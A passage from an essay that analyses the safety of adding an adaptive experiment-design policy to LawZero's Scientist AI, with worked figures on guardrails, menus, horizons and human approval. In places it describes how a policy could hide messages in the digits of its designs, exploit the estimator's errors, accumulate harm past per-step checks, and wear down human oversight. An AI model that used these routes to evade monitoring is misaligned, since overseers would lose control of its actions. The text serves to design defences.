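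Fornasiere and colleagues consider a similar problem for the estimator. If several predictions fit the world equally well, they suggest choosing among them without regard to consequences, for example by picking the one that is least committal about the future. Ignoring consequences is a poor rule for choosing experiments. If two doses are equally informative and one makes patients ill, choosing by coin flip would select the harmful dose half the time.

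Operators could instead write down a second criterion, such as choosing the least invasive design whose expected total information is within 0.01 bits of the best. Over 30 experiments, this would lose at most 0.3 bits of expected information.

The estimator has no unique answer when a question's premise is impossible. A conditional probability is the probability that the premise and the conclusion are both true, divided by the probability of the premise. If the premise is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer fits. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues would reject such questions, and possibly also those with very improbable premises.

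A design policy makes the second part of this rule hard to apply. Training uses the probability of each next outcome given the history so far. Any one history of 30 yes-or-no results with even odds has a probability of about one in a billion, so a fixed cut-off would reject ordinary histories along with contradictory ones. The program would have to compare each history with others of the same length.

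### Training isolated from the world

DAD meets this condition because it trains only in simulation and its weights stay fixed in use. A policy retrained during the experiment, as in *Step-DAD*, does not, because live results affect its weights.

Even with DAD, results from real experiments can reach the estimator later. The research cycle in the 2025 proposal adds new observations to the data, and developers may train the next estimator on them. The policy then influences that estimator's training data.

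This doesn't necessarily introduce a bias. After a series of experiments, the posterior is

p(θ|h) ∝ p(θ) × p(y₁|θ,ξ₁) × p(y₂|θ,ξ₂) × …

The policy does not appear in the formula, because it chose each design using only earlier results, which are already in the history. The formula is valid if the record is complete and the model is correct. It fails if someone leaves out disappointing experiments, or if the policy keeps choosing a broken instrument that the model treats as perfect.

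LawZero's safety argument also requires that nobody has adversarially curated the observations. A policy that has learned to exploit the model's errors could produce a dataset much like one an adversary would choose, even though nobody intended it.

Real outcomes can also affect a system without any change to its weights. If a laboratory tries ten policies and keeps the one with the most impressive results, it has selected a policy by its consequences. The 2026 safety paper rules this out for predictors by requiring that deployment outcomes not influence the selection of later versions. A laboratory would need to adopt the same rule for policies.

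A shared network like ALINE's does the most direct damage to the claim, because the policy's rewards can then change the estimator itself.

### No memory between queries

The estimator keeps no memory, but a policy needs the history to adapt, so the claim that the system has no memory fails during a series of experiments. A weaker version holds if the program clears the history after each series and the weights stay fixed, because then nothing passes from one participant to the next. An operator can test this by giving the policy the same history on two different days and checking that it returns the same design.

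The program may also have to include the history in its questions to the estimator. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden agent could work out its own situation from clues in a question, and one of their safeguards is to leave out any reference to the AI. A history is a record of an AI's choices, but the program can describe it as readings at certain positions, without mentioning what chose those positions.

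A policy could hide a message in the digits of a very precise design. A position between 0 and 1 with six decimal places can carry about 20 bits, while a choice from 16 positions can carry 4. The risk is remote for DAD's small network, but less remote for a policy built on a language model. Rounding designs to the precision the experiment needs would remove most of the space for a hidden message.

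### More computing power makes the system safer

Bengio and colleagues argue that the estimator's training objective has a single best solution and that more computing power brings the network closer to it. They contrast this with current AI systems, where they report that the tendency towards deception grows with more training.

The claim is reasonable but limited for the estimator. More computing power brings its answers closer to the correct posterior for its data and prior, but can't reveal a broken instrument if nothing in the data points to the fault. The 2026 safety paper acknowledges the same limit: its guarantee is relative to that posterior, not to the truth.

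With more computing power, the policy also searches harder for designs that score well, including those that score well by mistake. Suppose every design has a true value of 0.5 bits, and the estimator's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The table shows how much the highest score exceeds that design's true value, on average.

| Designs searched | Excess, in bits | Excess with an estimator twice as accurate |
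|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The better estimator with the largest search gives a more exaggerated score than the worse estimator with the smallest search. If some designs have larger errors than others, a harder search will also tend to pick the designs with larger errors.

The 2025 proposal anticipates this problem, warning that a policy optimized against an overconfident model can find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. It recommends averaging over many theories instead of trusting one, which works if the average is exact and the prior is sound. The scores then already account for the chance that a promising design will do worse than it appears, so the highest-scoring design doesn't systematically fall short of its score.

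The remaining danger comes from a bad prior and from errors in approximating the average. Bengio and colleagues suggest putting confidence intervals around the estimator's answers. A developer could then score each design by the low end of its interval.

A laboratory can also check whether extra training still helps in reality by hiding a signal source in a known place, letting the policy search for it, and recording how much probability the posterior assigns to the true location. If more training keeps raising the predicted information but not this probability, the policy is probably learning to exploit the model. More computing power would then make the system worse unless it were used to improve the estimator.

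### A harm check on each experiment

LawZero's guardrail compares the risk of harm if the system releases an output with the risk if it withholds it. In the 2026 safety paper, the guardrail blocks the output if the difference in log-odds exceeds a threshold, where the odds for a probability of harm p are p/(1−p). The same check could apply to experiments, and it would catch a single experiment that is clearly dangerous.

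Checking each experiment separately can miss harm that builds up. Suppose the check blocks any experiment that multiplies the odds of harm by more than about 2.7 (a threshold of 1 in natural logarithms). If a policy proposes 20 experiments that each double the odds, every experiment passes, but the probability of harm rises from one in a million to about 51%.

The check fails here because it compares each experiment with stopping now, and stopping now already carries the risk from earlier experiments. Comparing each experiment with never having started the series would solve the problem. The check would then block the second experiment, because it would raise the odds to four times their starting value.

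Some harms arise only from a combination, as when two drugs may each be safe alone but dangerous together. A check can catch this when the policy proposes the second drug, but only if the program also mentions the first drug when it questions the estimator, because the estimator has no memory.

Other series of experiments become dangerous to stop. Suppose that on the fifth day of a drug trial, continuing and stopping abruptly each carry a 30% risk. The difference is zero, so another dose passes the check, even though the trial should have been rejected before the first dose.

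Bengio and colleagues intend the guardrail to account for long-term harm. To do so before the first experiment, the estimator has to predict the policy's later choices. This is straightforward with a fixed policy, because the program could run it to simulate thousands of complete series of experiments and use the estimator to assess how likely each is to cause harm.

DAD's hidden-source network makes 30 choices in about 0.05 seconds, so 3,000 series of 30 would take two and a half minutes, plus the estimator's time. If none of the 3,000 led to harm, the risk of harm per series within the simulation would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A policy that retrains during the experiment would need a new check each time it retrained.

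These checks share the estimator's blind spots. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain why this matters using ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated. A policy and a guardrail that use the same estimator are close to the perfectly correlated case. If the estimator doesn't account for an interaction between two drugs, that interaction won't lead the policy to avoid the combination or the guardrail to block it.

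Repeated attempts weaken the check further. Suppose it misses 1% of harmful designs, and the program requests a replacement after every rejection. If the policy keeps proposing different harmful designs, the chance that at least one of the first 100 gets through is about 63%. The program should therefore stop after a few rejections and alert a person.

### Why a laboratory might add the policy anyway

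The 2025 proposal's remaining reply is that people run the experiments and can refuse to run them. This offers real protection when experiments are slow. For example, a doctor who draws blood every few hours has time to consider each suggestion.

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such arrangements are unstable. Tool AIs only provide information and leave every action to people, and Gwern gives two reasons to expect that agents will replace them.

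One reason is speed. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. The problem is worse for design policies, which are attractive mainly because they decide almost instantly. A person who took one minute to approve each of 30 designs would add half an hour to 0.05 seconds of computing. Gwern also expects people to check a system's answers less as they come to trust it, so the protection may weaken even if the rule stays in place.

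The other reason is that systems that choose their own data learn better. Suppose a system has to find a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. It needs roughly a thousand examples if their positions are random. If it chooses each position, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs ten. Gwern cites theoretical results that show similar savings, as well as clinical trials that can stop early because they adapt to their results.

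Gwern argues more generally that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always do what a tool does by taking no action except to answer.

This strongly supports letting a system choose data, but it supports a policy that looks ahead less strongly. Halving an interval is a greedy strategy, and the experiment generator in the 2025 proposal already chooses data greedily. The general argument also concerns the best possible agent, which training may not find. In the pendulum experiment, for example, an optimized fixed list of designs gathered slightly more information than the trained policies, even though every such list is itself a possible policy.

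Gwern accepts that systems with more freedom are harder to build and need more computing power and sometimes more data, but expects their advantage to grow as tasks become harder. Gwern also cites Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

Dung and Mai raise a similar concern in a comparison of seven alignment techniques. They find that Scientist AI has among the fewest ways to fail. Its central weakness is the "safety tax", the performance that developers give up to get a safer system. They expect a Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than conventional models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason not to use it. They suggest that publicly funded projects may be better able to accept the lower performance.

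A design policy would reduce the safety tax for scientific work, but would also make the scientist AI less safe. The pressure to add one is likely to be strongest where experiments are fast and adapting to results helps a lot, as in the search for hidden sources. It should be weak for problems like the death process, where a fixed plan gathers 96% as much information as DAD.

### What each protection costs

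A laboratory that does add a policy can limit it in several ways. The information losses below come from different problems, so they show how much information a protection can lose but can't be used to rank the protections exactly.

| Design choice | Example of information lost | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 0.08 of 1.58 bits when cutting a line, 1.8 of 7.0 nats when comparing baskets on a budget | Steps whose only benefit comes later | Broken instruments, harmful single experiments |
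| Horizon of two experiments | 13 of 29 bits when a perfect instrument is available after one step | Long preparation | Preparation that pays off within the horizon |
| Fixed menu | 0.01 of 1.58 bits when cutting a line only at tenths | Any action that is not on the menu | Faulty or dangerous items, bad combinations |
| Sampling in proportion to information | 0.13 of 0.80 bits per experiment | Rare errors in the scores | Common errors |
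| Separate weights | No clear loss | Changes to the estimator from the policy's rewards | Everything the policy does |
| Human approval of a fixed plan | 2.1 of 10.9 nats in location finding, 2.5 of 5.0 in temporal discounting, 0.09 of 2.11 in the death process | Harm across a series that people can recognize | Harm that people miss |

#### Greedy choice and short horizons

Greedy choice removes the reward for gaining access to something that is useful only later. This safeguard is weaker if the target of learning is very broad, because the step that gains access may then count as informative in itself. In the predator experiments of Blau and colleagues, a greedy method gathered as much information as the trained policy, so a laboratory should test a greedy method before accepting the risks of look-ahead.

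Bengio and colleagues suggest using short planning horizons to prevent complex and dangerous plans. In the perfect-instrument example, preparation is worthwhile only if it takes less than 47% of the horizon. A policy trained for 30 experiments could benefit from up to 14 preparatory steps, and one trained for 10 from up to four. A shorter horizon therefore limits how elaborate the preparation can be, but it also rules out useful work such as a long calibration.

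The program also has to enforce the limit on the number of experiments, because training a policy on short sequences doesn't make it stop there. Foster and colleagues' network still performed well when it ran past the 30 measurements it was trained for.

#### Fixed menus

Limiting the policy to a menu of experiments gives more protection but yields less information. In the example of the line with two cuts, a menu that allows only tenths moves the cuts from one third and two thirds to 0.3 and 0.7, which loses about a sixth as much information as greedy choice does. If the menu has no option for requesting funds, the policy cannot request them, however far ahead it looks. People still have to check the items, and some combinations of them, before the series starts. The loss of information would be greater in research that depends on inventing new kinds of experiment.

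#### Sampling instead of maximizing

Suppose there are 1,000 designs to choose from. One is worthless but mistakenly scored at 2 bits, and the others are correctly scored at 0.5 bits. A maximizer always chooses the worthless design. A GFlowNet that samples in proportion to the score chooses it about 0.4% of the time, which gives about an 11% chance of choosing it at least once in 30 experiments.

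This protection depends on a setting that developers can change. If they raise every score to the tenth power to favour the best designs, the GFlowNet samples the worthless one 99.9% of the time. Bengio and colleagues mention that such adjustments can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer, and warn that sampling highly probable plans might mimic reward maximization.

#### Separate weights

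Bracher and colleagues' method keeps most of these weights separate, and their results show no sign of a large drawback. LawZero's claims about the estimator require separate weights, but separating them does not restrain the policy.

#### Human approval of whole plans

A person can read a list of 30 designs, but an adaptive plan is a tree that branches on each answer. With ten yes-or-no questions, it can have up to 1,023 points where the policy chooses a question, and with 30 it can have more than a billion. Nobody can approve such a plan line by line, so a reviewer has to rely on simulated examples or insist on a fixed plan.

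Approving experiments in stages is a compromise. On the baskets problem, a fixed list of experiments that a computer revised once, halfway through, yielded 13.01 nats of information, compared with 10.18 for DAD and 13.88 for the retrained policy. Two approvals would have been enough to get most of the information. But in the search for one source, revising the list gained almost nothing.

#### Combining the protections

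A fixed menu and separate weights are the best starting point, because they have few drawbacks and work regardless of what the policy has learned. A long horizon adds little danger if the menu contains only harmless designs. If a policy writes its own procedures in ordinary language, no complete menu exists, so greedy choice and approval in stages are worth using despite their greater drawbacks.

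### What an honest safety claim would say

Calling the combined system non-agentic because its estimator is non-agentic would be misleading. LawZero's formal argument covers only the estimator, and even there it does not cover harm from honest mistakes or misuse.

*AI Safety* treats the Scientist AI as one part of a wider system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. A claim about the whole system would also need evidence from those parts.

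For example, suppose a hospital uses the system to schedule ten blood samples per patient. It could honestly make the following claim:

- The policy seeks information about how quickly the drug leaves the body, and it plans ahead to get it.
- It can choose only from 40 sampling times, and doctors have approved any combination of ten.
- The argument that the estimator has no goals applies only to the estimator, which shares no weights with the policy and does not change during the study.
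- In 3,000 simulated series, the estimator found no case in which the risk of a listed harm exceeded the hospital's limit, compared with taking no samples.
- This result depends on the estimator's model of patients. A separate team tested the model and the instruments on samples with known drug concentrations.
- The claim does not cover unlisted harms, misuse or errors that both the estimator and the separate team missed.
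- It expires if anyone retrains the policy, adds to the menu or lets the system order its own tests.
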